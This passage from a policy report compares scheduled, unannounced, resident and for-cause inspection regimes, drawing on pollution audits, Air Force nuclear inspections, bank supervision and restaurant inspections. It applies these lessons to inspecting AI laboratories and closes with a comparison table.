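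The same team studied a weakness of scheduled audits in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment in which the team assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

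Audits under Illinois's SB 315 share part of this weakness, since AI developers choose their own auditors. Making the audits unannounced would not stop an auditor from being lenient in order to be hired again. AI audits are also harder to recheck than a chimney reading, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a safety process is adequate. But a second team could at least repeat the tests and compare the settings.

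### Nuclear units in the US Air Force

The closest military precedent concerns nuclear weapons. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody realised they were missing for about 36 hours. Later reviews found that the air force had neglected its nuclear work for years. They recommended nuclear inspections with little or no notice, because units that knew the inspection date months ahead could rehearse.

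Several nuclear units failed inspections in 2008 and 2009, but surprise may not explain the failures, because the air force had also made its inspections stricter. The unit at Minot failed an inspection it had known about and prepared for. Inspectors found serious faults in its security, including a guard playing a game on his phone. No published study appears to separate the effect of shorter notice from that of stricter inspections.

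More inspection also did harm. In 2014, during a drug investigation, the air force discovered that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly proficiency tests or had known about cheating. No inspection had detected it. Officers felt they needed perfect scores for promotion, although the pass mark was 90 per cent. Reviews that year found that nuclear units faced too many inspections and had come to treat passing them as the goal.

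The air force had already begun to change its wider inspection system in 2013. It asked wing commanders to inspect their own units continuously, with outside inspectors checking their work over about two years. One aim was to stop units from spending months preparing for a single large visit. This approach relies more on commanders, which is a risk if a commander is breaking the rules.

An AI inspectorate could use the air force's practical arrangements, which let cleared inspectors enter some of its most sensitive sites at little or no notice without stopping the mission. The standards will be harder to copy. Nuclear crews follow detailed written procedures, so an inspector can tell whether someone has skipped a step, but much of the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI is not binding. The Malmstrom case is also a reason to let a unit pass with minor faults that it has reported itself,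 because units will learn to hide faults if their commanders' careers depend on perfect results.

### Inspectors who stay

In principle, resident inspectors do not have to choose between surprise and depth. They see ordinary conditions every day, know the staff and can follow a problem for months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used them at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and supervisors of the largest American banks assign permanent teams of examiners to each one.

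Resident inspectors, who are stationed at a site, can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The leak had continued for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. They knew of some warning signs, such as filters that kept clogging with rust and acid deposits, but did not connect them with the lid. A visiting corrosion specialist might have made the connection.

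Bank supervision gives clearer evidence that examiners matter. In 1983 a regional regulator of American savings banks moved from Little Rock to Dallas and lost most of its supervisory staff. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the banks it oversaw then took more risks than similar banks elsewhere, and failed more often. The study is about having fewer examiners of any kind, so it does not prove that examiners need to be permanent.

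Permanent examiners may also see a problem and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings against it. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that they had been too slow to make the bank fix them. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim, found that some supervisors deferred too much to the banks.

Inspectors can become less effective at a familiar site even when they have no wish to please the host. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 per cent more violations than those who had been there before. They ruled out favouritism as the main reason. Restaurants had learned what each inspector cared about, and inspectors paid closer attention on their first visit. Both could easily happen at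 an AI laboratory. For example, an assessor who has read the same monitoring dashboard for a year may stop questioning it.

Regulators usually rotate inspectors to keep them independent of their hosts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years. Shorter postings would suit AI, though very short ones would waste the months it takes to learn a company's software. Random assignment also helps, but it is not enough if the host can offer favours later. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities and the outside firms that operate their pollution monitors. Which firm a city was assigned was unrelated to the city's characteristics, yet air pollution dropped around the time cities signed other contracts with their monitoring firms. An AI inspectorate should therefore ban its inspectors, and the organisations that employ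 them, from selling other services to the host.

Embedded assessors at AI companies lack the legal powers of bank examiners, which makes it harder to resist pressure from the host. Residents at a military headquarters would find it hard to stay independent for a different reason, because they would live and eat with the officers they inspected, and perhaps share their dangers. This was less of a problem for treaty inspectors at missile factories, who worked for a rival state. A ministry could station residents only at the few sites with the most dangerous systems and send a fresh team, unannounced, to check both the residents' work and the unit's.

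### Comparing the four

The table compares scheduled inspections, unannounced inspections, resident inspectors and for-cause inspections. For-cause inspections often find serious problems. In 2021, when the pandemic had stopped most routine visits and the FDA concentrated on urgent ones, 30 per cent of its drug inspections led to its most serious rating, compared with 13 per cent in 2019. The table's cost ratings for AI inspections are judgements, since no one has measured those costs.

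| Kind of inspection | Best purpose for AI | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Examining training data, test records and safety processes in depth, with experts present | High for each audit, including the host's preparation | The host can correct settings and rehearse staff beforehand |
| Unannounced | Seeing which version and safeguards are in use; deterring violations that are quick to hide | Low to moderate for a short visit, plus some wasted trips | Little time for difficult questions, and key staff may be away |
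| For-cause | Finding the source of an incident or following up a complaint | Unpredictable, and high if the investigation takes months | Misses problems that nobody has reported, and may discourage reporting |
| Resident | Following frequent changes at a few very dangerous or important sites | Highest for each site, because staff are there all year | Inspectors may grow too close to the host or stop noticing familiar faults |
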